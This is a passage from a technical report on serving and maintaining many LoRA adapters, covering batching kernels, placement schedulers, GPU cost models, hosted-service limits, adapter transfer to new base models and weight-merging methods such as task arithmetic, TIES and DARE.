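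Researchers disagree about the cause. According to Li, Lu and colleagues, Punica's kernel pads smaller adapters, so its speed depends on the highest rank in the batch, while the speed of S-LoRA's kernel depends on the average rank. Jaiswal and colleagues argue that the highest rank determines the speed of both, because S-LoRA's kernel still arranges its work around the largest adapter. The 84% figure doesn't settle the question, because adding rank-128 requests raises both the average and the highest rank. It also measures prefill, whereas Li, Lu and colleagues measured decoding.

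This difference affects which server a scheduler should choose for a new request. In an example from Li, Lu and colleagues, the first server has 24 requests of rank 32 and the second has 16 of rank 64. A new rank-64 request arrives, and each decoding step must stay under 36 ms. With Punica's kernel, the request should go to the second server, where the maximum rank is already 64. On the first, it would slow down all 24 requests and miss the target. With S-LoRA's kernel, it should go to the first server, because the second has the higher total rank. CaraServe predicts these effects from earlier measurements and picks the server where the new request would harm performance least. This reduced the average time per token by up to 36% compared with common scheduling policies.

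CaraServe's scheduler chooses only among servers that already hold the adapter a request needs. Jaiswal and colleagues point out that its successor, Toppings, assumes a copy of every adapter on every server, which becomes impractical with hundreds of large adapters. Their system, LoRAServe, gives each server a subset, chosen using each adapter's rank and recent demand so that adapters of similar rank tend to share a server and no server gets too much traffic. It revises the placement as demand changes. If a server needs an adapter it doesn't have, it fetches the weights from another machine over a fast network.

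The placement had to be dynamic because demand at Company X was irregular. Of its five busiest adapters, one followed a daily cycle and another was steady for most of the week and then surged. The company also couldn't shift work freely between regions, because it had trained models on customer data that had to stay within certain boundaries.

On traces from Company X and a public source, LoRAServe achieved up to twice the throughput of existing systems, cut the wait for the first token to as little as a ninth, and met the same targets with up to 50% fewer GPUs. These are best-case results, but they come from production traffic, so they are better evidence for large libraries than S-LoRA's synthetic tests.

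An organisation that trains its own adapters can avoid much of this problem by giving them all the same rank. NVIDIA's *Benchmarking LoRA Models* recommends this as an option for better batching and lists 8, 16, 32 and 64 as common choices. Rank 32 was almost as good as rank 64 in O'Neill and colleagues' tests, so if that result holds more widely, using a single rank would reduce quality only slightly. A cloud provider whose customers bring their own adapters can't impose a rank so easily.

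### When the adapters in use don't fit

S-LoRA's design relies on the adapters for one batch fitting in GPU memory alongside the base model and the KV caches. That was easy with rank-8 adapters for attention matrices. It is much harder with mixture-of-experts models, where an adapter may need separate matrices for every expert. Chen, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *InfiniLoRA*, give these sizes for rank-64 adapters:

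| Base model | Experts per layer | Size of one adapter | Adapters per 100 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | none | 0.21 GB | 474 |
| Llama 3 70B | none | 1.05 GB | 95 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 8 | 1.69 GB | 59 |
| Qwen3 30B A3B | 128 | 6.18 GB | 16 |

Chen, Ruan and colleagues showed the effect with 256 adapters for Mixtral on eight GPUs, which ran four copies of the base model. The four copies took up 376 GB of the GPUs' 768 GB of memory. The adapters would have needed another 433 GB, so they could not all fit even without a KV cache. When only a small share of the adapters fitted, the slowest 5% of requests waited hundreds of seconds for their first token, compared with a target of a quarter of a second.

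The waits were so long because, during decoding, an adapter stays in memory until the last request using it finishes. A request for an adapter that isn't loaded can't start until another adapter leaves memory. Batches also shrink, so the GPUs do less work while the queue grows. Adding more copies of the base model helps little, since each copy uses most of the memory added with it. Spreading one copy over more GPUs leaves more room for adapters but slows every step, because the GPUs communicate more.

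InfiniLoRA puts the adapters on separate GPUs. The GPUs that hold the base model send each layer's inputs to this adapter server, which computes the low-rank products and sends them back. Meanwhile, the base-model GPUs multiply the same inputs by the base experts' weights, so the round trip adds little time if it finishes before that multiplication does. The operator can add memory for adapters without adding another copy of the base model.

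The adapter work barely fits within the time the base calculation takes. In one of the better layouts for Mixtral, with batches of 128, sending the inputs, computing the adapter products and returning them took 494 microseconds in total, while the base experts took 492. With batches of 256, the round trip took 846 microseconds and the base experts took 763, so part of the round trip could no longer overlap with the base calculation. In a test of the individual design choices, separating the adapters alone raised the wait for the first token among the slowest 5% from 0.78 to 0.99 seconds. The wait fell below 0.78 seconds only after the team also overlapped the work, loaded adapters layer by layer and wrote faster kernels.

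Across five mixture-of-experts models, the finished system handled on average 3.05 times as many requests per second as vLLM's version of S-LoRA under strict response-time limits, using the same number of GPUs. Its raw throughput was only 7.3% higher. The system therefore helps interactive services much more than overnight processing, which can tolerate long queues.

Chen, Ruan and colleagues simulated the adapters' popularity and used base models with random weights. Random weights don't change the size of the multiplications, but a trained model may send tokens to its experts less evenly. They also tested only adapters on the experts' feed-forward matrices and didn't compare InfiniLoRA directly with Toppings or Chameleon.

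Shrinking the adapters also lets more of them fit in memory. *Compress then Serve* (2024) compresses many adapters jointly, and its method runs on Punica's kernel with one extra multiplication.

### Many different adapters in one batch

Even when all the adapters fit in memory, a batch takes longer if its requests use many different ones. Li, Wang and colleagues measured this in *LoRazor* (2026), using vLLM 0.30.0, released in September 2026. When they increased the number of different adapters in a batch of 256 requests from 8 to 128, the typical decoding step went from 22 to 49 ms for Llama-3.2-3B and from 36 to 80 ms for Mistral-7B.

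This seems to contradict Chen and colleagues, who saw almost no difference between batches with one adapter and batches with several. But they limited Punica's batches to 32 requests, so a batch could never contain more than 32 adapters. Larger batches are now realistic. NVIDIA gives 250 simultaneous users as an upper bound for an 8-billion-parameter model on one GPU. S-LoRA's throughput levelled off because the number of adapters in a batch stopped growing. With larger batches, that number stops growing later, so throughput falls further before it levels off.

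Much of the overhead turned out to be unnecessary. vLLM's kernel divides a batch into tiles of, for example, 16 requests, and reserves enough tiles for each adapter to process the whole batch. With 256 requests and 128 adapters, it reserves 16 tiles per adapter, or 2,048 in all. If each adapter has two requests, one tile per adapter, or 128 in all, would be enough. The other 1,920 are empty, but the GPU still has to schedule and check them.

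LoRazor reduces this overhead in two ways. GridTrim reserves only as many tiles as the busiest adapter in the batch needs, and it handles small and large groups of requests separately in the expand step. It does not change the required adapter calculation. StepTrim stops using a request's adapter partway through the answer, and the base model writes the rest.

StepTrim works because an adapter has much of its effect early on. Llama-3.2-3B solved 6% of a set of school mathematics problems without an adapter and 44% with one. When the adapter ran only during prefill, the model still solved 38%, because the KV cache the adapter helped produce continued to influence the answer. But on science questions, using the adapter only during prefill reduced accuracy from 90% to 53%, so a fixed stopping point doesn't suit every task.

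Li, Wang and colleagues tried two ways of choosing when to stop using an adapter. One tests several stopping points on validation data and picks a single one for each adapter. The other trains a small predictor for each adapter. They made the predictor's training examples by pausing an answer at various points, completing it with and without the adapter, and recording whether dropping the adapter turned a correct answer into a wrong one. Neither method was consistently better.

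With 128 adapters, LoRazor's throughput was 2.56 times vLLM's for Llama and 3.02 times for Mistral. GridTrim, which doesn't drop any adapter work, reached 2.33 and 2.44 times on its own, so it accounted for most of the improvement. StepTrim provided the rest, and accuracy fell by an average of 1.8 percentage points. With four adapters, LoRazor was only 4% to 12% faster than vLLM.

The 128 adapters were made by copying four adapters 32 times each. The server treated the copies as separate adapters, so the timings are still informative, but the accuracy results cover only four tasks. Requests were also spread evenly over the adapters. When 24 of them instead received about 80% of the traffic, the improvements fell to 2.05 and 2.24 times.

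Li, Wang and colleagues tested StepTrim on four tasks, all with answers that a program can check. They didn't test it with an adapter that enforces a house style or a policy, which has to work until the end of the response. Until someone does, GridTrim is the safer part of the system to adopt for such adapters.

### Kernels for mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts models also need more adapter operations. Each expert has two multiplications to adapt, one that widens the token's vector (combining the gate and up matrices) and one that narrows it again. The adapter needs a shrink step and an expand step for each, making four low-rank operations per expert. The server also has to sort the work by both expert and adapter at once, because the model sends each token to certain experts and each request has its own adapter. vLLM's earlier adapter kernels could sort only by adapter.

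*Efficiently serve dozens of fine-tuned models with vLLM on Amazon SageMaker AI*, by Robinson, Saupe and colleagues, describes how engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS) and the vLLM project added a kernel that does both. Their first version took ten times as long as the base model to produce the first token, mainly because a compiler setting rebuilt the kernel for every new prompt length while the GPU sat idle.

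The engineers fixed the setting and then improved the kernel. The shrink step, for example, produces only a few dozen numbers, but each is a sum of thousands of products. A standard kernel gives each sum to one group of GPU threads, which leaves most of the GPU idle. The new kernel splits each sum among several groups and adds up their partial results.

AWS tested GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with eight rank-32 adapters, 1,600-token prompts and 600-token answers. Between vLLM versions 0.11.1rc3 and 0.15.0, output speed rose by 454% to 144 tokens per second, which implies it started at about 26. Kernel settings that AWS tuned for its own cloud services raised it to 171. Some of the changes also helped models without mixture-of-experts layers, such as Qwen3 32B, which became 99% faster. Ordinary software updates can bring gains this large, so any "times faster than vLLM" claim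 is best read as specific to one version.

Robinson and colleagues don't report how fast GPT-OSS 20B generates text without adapters in the same test, so their figures don't show how much the adapters still slow it down. The times to the first token allow a rough estimate. Version 0.15.0 took 135 ms, 87% less than the first version, so the first version took about 1,040 ms. If that was ten times the base model's time, the base model took about 104 ms, and the adapters still added around 30% in version 0.15.0, or 20% with AWS's tuned kernels.

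## How much of the cost of maintaining per-task fine-tunes is saved?

Sharing one base model among tasks can save most of the serving cost when each task gets little traffic, but it saves almost nothing when every task keeps its own GPU busy. Training and storage also become cheaper, but they are a small part of the total. Each task still needs its own datasets and tests, so those costs don't shrink. Changing the base model usually means retraining or transferring every adapter.

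### Training, storage and serving

Running a GPU all year for one task will usually cost far more than training and storing that task's weights. Wyse's *Fireworks AI pricing, features, company info, and alternatives*, a third-party listing from April 2026, reports that Fireworks AI, which hosts open-weight models, charges from $0.50 per million training tokens and from $2.90 an hour for an A100 GPU. At those rates, one A100 costs about $25,400 a year, while training for three passes over 5,000 examples of 500 tokens each costs about $4, though larger models cost more to train. DigitalOcean's *Inference Pricing* lists storage for an imported model at $5 a month, or $60 a year.

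The table shows what remains of each cost under the three alternatives to N full copies.

| Cost | Separate adapters | Merged model | Multi-task training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | N cheaper runs | N runs, then the merge | one large run on all the data |
| Storage | one base model and N adapters | one model, plus the source adapters | one model |
| Serving hardware | enough for the total load and the adapter overhead | enough for the total load | enough for the total load |
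| Tests after one task changes | that task's tests | all N sets of tests | all N sets of tests |
| Monitoring | N tasks and the loading of adapters | N tasks | N tasks |
| New base model | retrain or transfer N adapters | retrain or transfer N adapters and merge again | repeat the large run |

LoRA reduces the hardware needed for each training run, by about a factor of three for GPT-3 according to Jaiswal and colleagues. Merging doesn't reduce the number of runs, because it requires N adapters that have already been trained. Multi-task training needs only one run, but it processes the data from every task, so total computation may be similar.

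### Serving costs and idle capacity

A simple model shows when sharing saves money. Let uᵢ be the load from task i at its busiest, as a fraction of what one GPU can handle. If every task has a dedicated copy of the model, each needs a whole number of GPUs:

dedicated GPUs = ⌈u₁⌉ + ⌈u₂⌉ + … + ⌈u_N⌉

The brackets mean rounding up. If no task needs more than one GPU, the total is N. A shared server has to round up only once:

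shared GPUs = ⌈(1 + c)(u₁ + u₂ + … + u_N)⌉

Here c is the extra work that the adapters cause. A merged or multi-task model follows the same formula with c = 0.

Robinson and colleagues describe five customers who each use 10% of a dedicated GPU. Their combined load is half a GPU, so one shared GPU can replace five, a saving of 80%. This is a vendor's calculation, not a measurement, but it follows directly from the model. If adapters add 20% to the work, the load rises to 0.6 of a GPU, so one GPU is still enough.

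If each of the five customers instead uses a whole GPU, the shared server needs five GPUs before any adapter overhead and six with an overhead of 20%. Fusing each adapter into its own copy of the base model would then be better, because it needs only five. With many tasks and the same overhead, sharing saves hardware only if the dedicated GPUs would be less than about 83% busy on average (1/1.2).

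| Load at the busiest time | Dedicated copies | Shared base model, 20% overhead | Merged or multi-task model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tasks at 10% of a GPU each | 5 GPUs | 1 | 1 |
| 5 tasks at 50% each | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 tasks at 100% each | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| 1,000 tasks with very uneven demand | 1,010 | 24 | 20 |

The last row assumes a total load of 20 GPUs, with five tasks equally sharing 72% of it, which is close to the pattern at Company X. Those five tasks need 15 dedicated GPUs. The other 995 together have less than six GPUs' worth of work, but would need 995 GPUs if each had a dedicated copy. Almost all the saving comes from these rarely used tasks. Fusing each of the five busy adapters into its own copy of the base model and serving the rest from a shared one would take 22 GPUs, slightly fewer than putting everything on the shared server.

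Merging therefore saves little hardware beyond what separate adapters already save. In the five-customer example it saves nothing more, and in the last row it saves four of 24 GPUs. The gain could be larger when the adapters are too big to fit in GPU memory together, a case the model does not cover.

The model also assumes that every task is busiest at the same time. If the peaks come at different hours, a shared server needs fewer GPUs than the formula gives, while dedicated copies still need enough GPUs for each task's own peak.

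The comparison with dedicated copies overstates the savings from sharing in one respect, because a dedicated copy doesn't have to run all day. Fireworks AI charges for on-demand GPUs only while they are in use, so a company could start a copy for an overnight job and then shut it down. This works less well for a task that gets a few requests every hour, because each restart has to load the full model.

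### Hosted adapters

The saving on a hosted service also depends on the provider's terms. Fireworks AI advertises that customers pay for only one set of GPUs even when they serve hundreds of adapters. That can be true only while the adapters' combined traffic fits on those GPUs.

Fireworks AI offers two ways to run an adapter on a dedicated deployment. "Live merge" fuses one adapter into the base model and, according to the company, runs as fast as the base model. "Multi-LoRA" keeps several adapters separate on one deployment and is slower, especially with many simultaneous requests. For some base models, customers can also run an adapter on shared servers and pay per token. This may be the cheapest option for a rarely used task, because customers don't pay for idle GPUs.

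Multi-LoRA on Fireworks AI doesn't work with base models compressed to 8 or 4 bits per weight, which is how the company runs many of them by default. The customer has to switch to a 16-bit version, so a 70-billion-parameter model needs about 140 GB for its weights instead of the 70 GB it needs at 8 bits. With only two tasks, sharing one 16-bit copy could require as much memory as running two 8-bit copies, each with its adapter merged into the weights.

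Together AI, another hosting company, limits how many adapters can share an endpoint, its name for a running deployment. According to Together AI's *Serve multiple LoRA adapters on one endpoint*, a guide from July 2026 to a feature in beta, 17 models accept adapters:

- Gemma 3 and 4, Mixtral 8x7B, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Scout accept up to 16 adapters per endpoint.
- Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 models, from 0.8 to 397 billion parameters, accept up to 5.

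A library of 1,000 adapters would need 200 endpoints at 5 adapters per endpoint, or 63 at 16, however little traffic it had. For a large library of rarely used adapters, these limits matter more than the total load. The guide also restricts which matrices an adapter can modify. Adapters on Mixtral can modify only the attention matrices, although Thinking Machines found that attention-only adapters did clearly worse on the models it tested.

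The Together AI limits may have changed, because the guide describes the first version of the company's endpoint system, which customers can no longer use to create endpoints.

An organisation that runs its own server avoids such limits. NVIDIA's *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, which documents an older release of its model-serving software, sets no maximum number of stored adapters. According to Robinson and colleagues, vLLM can serve adapters for several mixture-of-experts families, including GPT-OSS, Qwen3 and DeepSeek. Renting the GPUs directly may also cost less, though the organisation then has to employ engineers to run the server. Morph's *Together AI Pricing*, a blog post from another vendor, gives $3.99 an hour for an H100 in a Together AI cluster in July 2026, while Wyse lists $6 for an H100 deployment at Fireworks AI.

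These services accept adapters only for models with open weights. OpenAI, whose main models are closed, is withdrawing its fine-tuning service. A user in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* quoted an email in which the company said that existing active customers can run training jobs until 6 January 2027, after which nobody can start new ones. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, tuned models will keep working until the company retires their base models.

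### Datasets, tests and changes to one task

None of the arrangements reduces the number of datasets or test suites. An organisation with 50 tasks still has to collect good examples of each, decide what counts as a correct answer, and check whether each new version does worse than the old one. Pooling the examples for multi-task training doesn't reduce the work of writing or checking them.

These fixed costs reduce the overall saving. In the five-customer example, sharing reduces the annual GPU bill from about $127,000 to $25,400 at the A100 price above. If maintaining the data and tests for each task also costs $25,400 a year, the total falls from $254,000 to $152,400, a saving of 40% instead of 80%. The maintenance figure is an assumption, and it could easily be higher for a task that needs expert reviewers.

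Separate adapters have a clear advantage when one task changes. The developer trains a new adapter, runs that task's tests and replaces the old file. NVIDIA's software can regularly check a folder for new adapters and add them without a restart. The other tasks keep the same base weights and adapters, so their answers should not change apart from small rounding differences. If the new adapter is worse, the developer can restore the old one without affecting the other tasks.

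With a merged model, the developer has to merge again, which changes weights that every task uses. The developer then has to rerun all the tests, possibly several times while choosing new merge settings. Multi-task training has the same problem and also needs a new training run.

Suppose each of 50 tasks changes four times a year, for a total of 200 changes. Separate adapters need 200 runs of a single task's tests. A merged model needs 10,000 if the organisation releases every change separately, because each release requires all 50 sets of tests. Releasing changes together once a quarter cuts this to 200, but some improvements then wait up to three months, and a regression in one task could delay the whole release.

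A merged model can require less safety testing than an adapter library. Each adapter can change how the model responds to harmful requests, so every adapter in a library needs its own safety check. A merged model is a single set of weights and needs one check per release, though that check should still include prompts typical of each task.

Sharing a server also adds things to monitor. Fireworks AI warns that its system may silently ignore a customer's request for a hardware configuration that the company hasn't validated for the exact model version. The deployment can then answer as the base model, without the adapter. An ordinary uptime check would not detect this, because the server still answers. On Together AI, all the adapters on an endpoint share its capacity, so a surge in one customer's traffic can slow down the others.

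### A new base model

An adapter library is most expensive to maintain when the base model changes, and the library's owner doesn't always choose when that happens. *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apple's on-device model changed at least three times between mid-2025 and June 2026.

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ReLoRA*, estimate that retraining 2,000 adapters at four hours each on an A100 would take 8,000 GPU-hours. At $2.90 an hour, this would cost $23,200, slightly less than running one A100 for a year. Training on large datasets takes much longer. In their test on a language-inference task with 393,000 training examples, an adapter trained from scratch needed about 71 hours to reach the target accuracy.

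For a company that hosts other people's adapters, getting the training data may be harder than paying for the GPUs. Wang, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) point out in *Trans-LoRA* that cloud providers often don't keep their customers' confidential training data. Asking thousands of customers to send it again would be impractical.

#### Reusing the old weights

If the new base model has the same architecture, the old adapter will usually load, but it may work less well. Chen, Ni and colleagues tested this with personal adapters for 19 users, each trained to predict which of 15 tags the user would give a film. They copied the adapters from Qwen3-4B to a later release with the same architecture and vocabulary. Average accuracy fell from 58.9% to 51.6%, and the copied adapters got 23% of the previously correct answers wrong.

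A new generation of a base model often has a different number of layers or different kinds of layers, so the old adapter won't load. Some methods try to convert the adapter's weights. *Cross-LoRA* (2025), for example, aligns the main directions of the two models' weight matrices and needs no training data. Chen, Ni and colleagues used another method, LoRASuite, to convert an adapter from Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini. The new model scored 8.9% with the converted adapter and 26.3% with no adapter. LoRASuite's published code didn't support these models, so the team wrote its own version, which may explain part of the failure.

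Retraining can also start from the old adapter. ReLoRA begins with a weighted sum of the old adapter and a low-rank version of the change in the base model. It searches for good weights using 512 validation examples, then trains on the task data, at first keeping the adapter close to its starting point. On the language-inference task, it reached the target accuracy in about 8 hours instead of 71. Its average accuracy over six tasks was 89.9%, compared with 88.8% for adapters trained from scratch.

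Xu and colleagues simulated new base models by training the old ones further with LoRA, so the changes were probably milder than those between two commercial releases. When Chen, Ni and colleagues tested a real release, retraining from the old adapter was 1 point worse than retraining from a general film-tagging adapter already trained for the new model, which is a stronger baseline than starting from scratch. *GRAFT* (2026) also starts from an adapter made for another model, but uses it to learn new tasks. Both GRAFT and ReLoRA need training data for the target task.

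#### Using the old model as a teacher

When the original data are gone, the old model and its adapter can label new examples. In Trans-LoRA, the new base model writes prompts similar to five saved examples. A second small adapter, the discriminator, rejects prompts that don't resemble the original data. The old model and its adapter answer the rest, and the new adapter learns from those answers. The organisation has to train the discriminator while it still has the original data, so it must plan for the transfer.

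Wang and colleagues tested the method on 86 tasks. On a set of 27 reasoning tasks, the original adapters for Llama 2 7B averaged 43.3%. Transferred to Llama 2 13B, they averaged 43.4%, while the larger model alone scored 37.9%. Removing the discriminator lowered the transferred average to 42.0%, and training on random Wikipedia text gave 37.3%, slightly worse than using no adapter. A few tasks lost accuracy because the new model inferred the task incorrectly from the examples and generated questions with no correct answer. On one of these, using 15 saved examples instead of 5 raised performance by 13%.

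Wang and colleagues call the transfer "lossless", but they mainly compare the transferred adapter with the old adapter and with the new model alone. They don't show how much better an adapter retrained on the original data would have been. The method also doesn't clearly save computation. Each transfer took an average of 10 hours on a V100, an older GPU, so 2,000 transfers would take about 20,000 GPU-hours.

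Heirloom includes the missing comparison with retraining. It keeps the original inputs but not the correct answers, and trains the new adapter to match the probabilities that the old model gives each possible answer. The table shows the change in film-tagging accuracy in percentage points, with the share of previously correct answers that became wrong in brackets.

| Method | Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3-4B to Qwen3.5-4B | Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini |
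|---|---|---|---|
| General film-tagging adapter, no personal training | −15.4 (47%) | −12.1 (38%) | −13.7 (38%) |
| Generated prompts, TuneShift-KD's filter | −4.6 (21%) | −4.9 (21%) | −3.3 (16%) |
| Generated prompts, Trans-LoRA's filter | −1.3 (15%) | −2.1 (16%) | −1.5 (13%) |
| Heirloom with stored inputs | +1.9 (14%) | +0.6 (15%) | −0.3 (13%) |
| Retraining on the original data | +2.4 (21%) | +2.3 (15%) | +0.1 (17%) |

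For the two rows with generated prompts, Chen, Ni and colleagues combined other researchers' filters with their own training method, so these results don't exactly reproduce the original systems. The differences between Heirloom and retraining are small compared with the noise in individual runs, since repeating the same retraining run for one user changed accuracy by 2 to 3 points on average. The experiment also covers only small models and a narrow task. In a test of headline writing, retraining on the original data did better than Heirloom.

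Even when average accuracy stayed the same or improved, the new model got 13% to 21% of previously correct answers wrong. Some of these changes may be due to training noise rather than the new base model. In two of the three upgrades, retraining changed more previously correct answers than Heirloom did, probably because Heirloom learns to imitate the old model while retraining starts again from the original labels.

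An average score is therefore not enough to approve an upgrade. OpenAI advises developers who switch models to send representative requests to both the old and new models and compare the outputs, response times and costs. With N tasks, that means N comparisons, even if the adapters cost almost nothing to transfer.

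## How do merging methods combine several adapters into one set of weights?

Most merging methods add the task vectors together, scale the result and add it to the base weights. They differ mainly in how they treat weights that different tasks change in opposite directions. LoRA adapters are harder to merge than full fine-tunes, so newer methods first rewrite the adapters' updates in a shared set of directions. Nearly all these methods have settings that work best when a developer tunes them on examples from every task.

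### Why merging can work at all

Averaging two networks trained from different random starting points usually produces a useless network. One reason is that the order of the units in a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two units along with their incoming and outgoing weights changes the positions of the weights but not the network's behaviour. Song and Zheng point out that a network with m hidden layers of n units each has (n!)^m equivalent orderings. Two separately trained networks will almost certainly have their units in different orders, so averaging them mixes weights with unrelated roles.

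Models fine-tuned from one base inherit its order, and fine-tuning usually moves the weights only a short distance. The models therefore tend to stay in the same loss basin, a region of possible weights where the loss is low. Researchers test for this by measuring the loss along a straight line between two models:

θ(α) = (1 − α)θ₁ + αθ₂, for α from 0 to 1

If the loss never rises noticeably above that of the worse endpoint, the models have linear mode connectivity, and any point between them is a usable model. Song and Zheng also give a limit on the harm from averaging two models:

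loss of the average − average of the two losses ≤ (c/8) × ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

Here c measures how sharply the loss can curve, and ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ is the distance between the two sets of weights. Halving the distance cuts the limit to a quarter.

This limit guarantees less when the models have learned different tasks, because it applies to one loss at a time. Suppose the first model was trained on invoices, the second was trained on contracts, and the loss measures errors on invoices. The second model's loss may be no better than the base model's, so the averaged model could lose half of the first model's improvement and still be within the limit. A merge keeps both skills only if each task vector also has little effect on the other task's inputs.

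If a network's output were a linear function of its weights, the effects of several task vectors would add up. In *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) tested whether this explains merging by replacing fine-tuned image models with linear approximations. After the task vectors were added, the linear versions were less accurate than the original models on every task, so the non-linear part must contribute. But the linear versions kept a larger share of the accuracy they had before merging, which suggests that their task vectors interfered less.

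The angle between task vectors is an unreliable guide to interference. Ilharco and colleagues found that vectors for different tasks are usually close to perpendicular, but perpendicular vectors can still conflict. Stoica, Ramesh and colleagues (2024) give a small example in *Model merging with SVD to tie the Knots*. Two networks start with both weights at zero and compute w₂ × max(0, w₁x). One learns the weights (w₁, w₂) = (1, 1) and responds only to positive inputs, while the other learns (−1, 1) and responds only to negative ones. Their task vectors are perpendicular, but adding them gives (0, 2), a network that outputs zero for every input.

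### Averaging and task arithmetic

Simple averaging takes the mean of the fine-tuned models' weights. With θ₀ for the base weights and τ₁ to τₙ for the task vectors, the result is:

θ = (θ₁ + … + θₙ)/n = θ₀ + (τ₁ + … + τₙ)/n

Each task contributes only 1/n of its update, so with eight tasks the model moves an eighth of the way along each task vector. Task arithmetic replaces 1/n with a scaling factor, λ:

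θ = θ₀ + λ(τ₁ + … + τₙ)

A larger λ applies more of every update, including the parts that interfere with other tasks. Ilharco and colleagues chose λ by testing merged models on held-out validation examples. With eight tasks, the usual default of 0.4 gives each update about three times the weight that averaging would.

Task vectors can also remove behaviour. To make GPT-2 Large less toxic, Ilharco and colleagues subtracted the task vector of the toxic copy described earlier:

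θ = θ₀ − λτ

The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Subtracting a random vector of similar size had no effect. Training the model directly to do worse on toxic text removed the toxic outputs but ruined its ordinary writing, raising perplexity above 10 billion.

Adding and subtracting task vectors can compensate for missing labels. To classify the sentiment of Yelp reviews, Ilharco and colleagues started with a task vector for the sentiment of Amazon reviews. They then added a vector from training on unlabelled Yelp text and subtracted one from training on unlabelled Amazon text. The smallest model's accuracy on Yelp rose from 88.6% to 89.9%, compared with 91.1% when it was trained on labelled Yelp reviews.

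### TIES

TIES ("trim, elect sign and merge") is designed to reduce interference between task vectors before combining them. *TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) identifies two ways that averaging loses information. A large change that matters to one task shrinks when the other tasks contribute values near zero, and changes with opposite signs cancel each other.

In their experiments, keeping only the largest 20% of the changes in each task vector worked about as well as keeping all of them. Reversing the signs of the largest changes steadily reduced performance, while reversing the rest made little difference. Even two models had some conflicting signs after trimming, and the share of conflicts grew with the number of models.

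The method has three steps:

1. **Trim.** In each task vector, keep the k% of entries with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero.
2. **Elect a sign.** For each weight, add up the trimmed values from all the tasks. The sign of the total becomes the sign for that weight.
3. **Average the agreeing entries.** For each weight, average only the values that have the elected sign, leaving out the zeros and the values with the opposite sign.

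The merged weights are θ₀ + λτ, where τ is the result of the third step.

Suppose three tasks have task vectors with four entries each. Trimming keeps the two largest entries in each vector.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| Task 2 | −0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.02 |
| Task 3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | −0.6 | 0.03 |
| Plain average | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
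| Task arithmetic, λ = 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Task 1 after trimming | 0.9 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Task 2 after trimming | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Task 3 after trimming | 0 | 0.7 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Elected sign | + | + | + | none |
| TIES, λ = 1 | 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0 |

For the first weight, TIES keeps task 1's full change of 0.9, whereas averaging reduces it to 0.27. For the third weight, the trimmed values add up to 0.3, so TIES elects the positive sign and averages 0.4 and 0.5.

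Both methods move the third weight in the opposite direction from task 3's training, which changed it by −0.6. The plain average changes it by +0.10 and TIES by +0.45. TIES nearly matches the changes from training on tasks 1 and 2, but it ends up further from task 3's value than the average does. If task 3 depends heavily on that weight, TIES could reduce performance on that task. Trimming can have a similar effect. Training on task 2 changed the first weight by −0.3, but TIES discards that value as too small and changes the weight by +0.9.

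Papers use different formulas for the third step. Yadav and colleagues divide by the number of models that agree, as does *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024). *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) divides by the total number of models, n, which gives (0.30, 0.43, 0.30, 0) in the example. No value of λ can turn one version into the other, because the first entry shrinks to a third of its size and the next two shrink to two thirds. Hitit and colleagues also set λ to 0.1 for TIES and 1 for task arithmetic. If their software followed the formula as printed, their TIES models must have stayed very close to the base model. Two papers that report results for TIES may therefore have tested quite different merges.

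Choosing the right signs could matter more than any other part of the method. Yadav and colleagues tested this with (IA)³ adapters, which rescale a model's internal values instead of adding low-rank matrices. TIES scored 66.4 with elected signs and 72.0 with signs copied from a model trained on all the tasks, which scored 73.1. But copying the signs is impractical because it requires the multi-task training that merging is meant to avoid.

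### DARE

DARE, or "drop and rescale", sets each entry of a task vector to zero with probability p and divides the surviving entries by 1 − p. *Language Models are Super Mario* (2023) introduced it after finding that a fine-tuned model can often lose 90% or even 99% of the changes made by fine-tuning and still perform almost as well.

With p = 0.5, for example, the first task vector in the table might lose its second and third entries and become (1.8, 0, 0, 0.10). Over many random draws, each entry averages to its original value. A single draw can still work because each output of a layer is a sum of many products, and their errors partly cancel.

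The errors grow as p rises. *DARE the Extreme* (2024) traces them to the rescaling factor, 1/(1 − p), and to the mean and variance of the products of weight changes and inputs. *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (2024) explains DARE's success by showing that it leaves the loss roughly unchanged, but the calculation includes only first-order effects.

*What a Weight Update Buys* (2026) adds the second-order term, which is proportional to p/(1 − p) and to the squares of the weight changes, where p is the share of entries dropped (the paper uses p for the share kept). The factor p/(1 − p) is 1 when DARE drops half the entries, 9 at 90% and 99 at 99%. The formula still underestimates the damage when fine-tuning has changed the weights a lot. For R1-Distill, whose fine-tuning changed the weights by 12% of their overall size, dropping half the entries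 did 2.1 times the predicted damage.

DARE makes it less common for several tasks to change the same weight. If it drops 90% of the entries in each of two task vectors, both entries for a given weight survive only 1% of the time. But DARE also makes the surviving entries ten times larger, so the sum of the task vectors is on average the same as in task arithmetic. DARE alone therefore doesn't determine which task takes priority when two conflict. Developers often follow it with TIES's sign election, a combination known as DARE-TIES.

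### What is special about LoRA adapters

A LoRA adapter comes as two matrices, A and B, and it might seem natural to average the A matrices and the B matrices separately. With two adapters, the product of the averages is:

½(B₁ + B₂) × ½(A₁ + A₂) = ¼(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)

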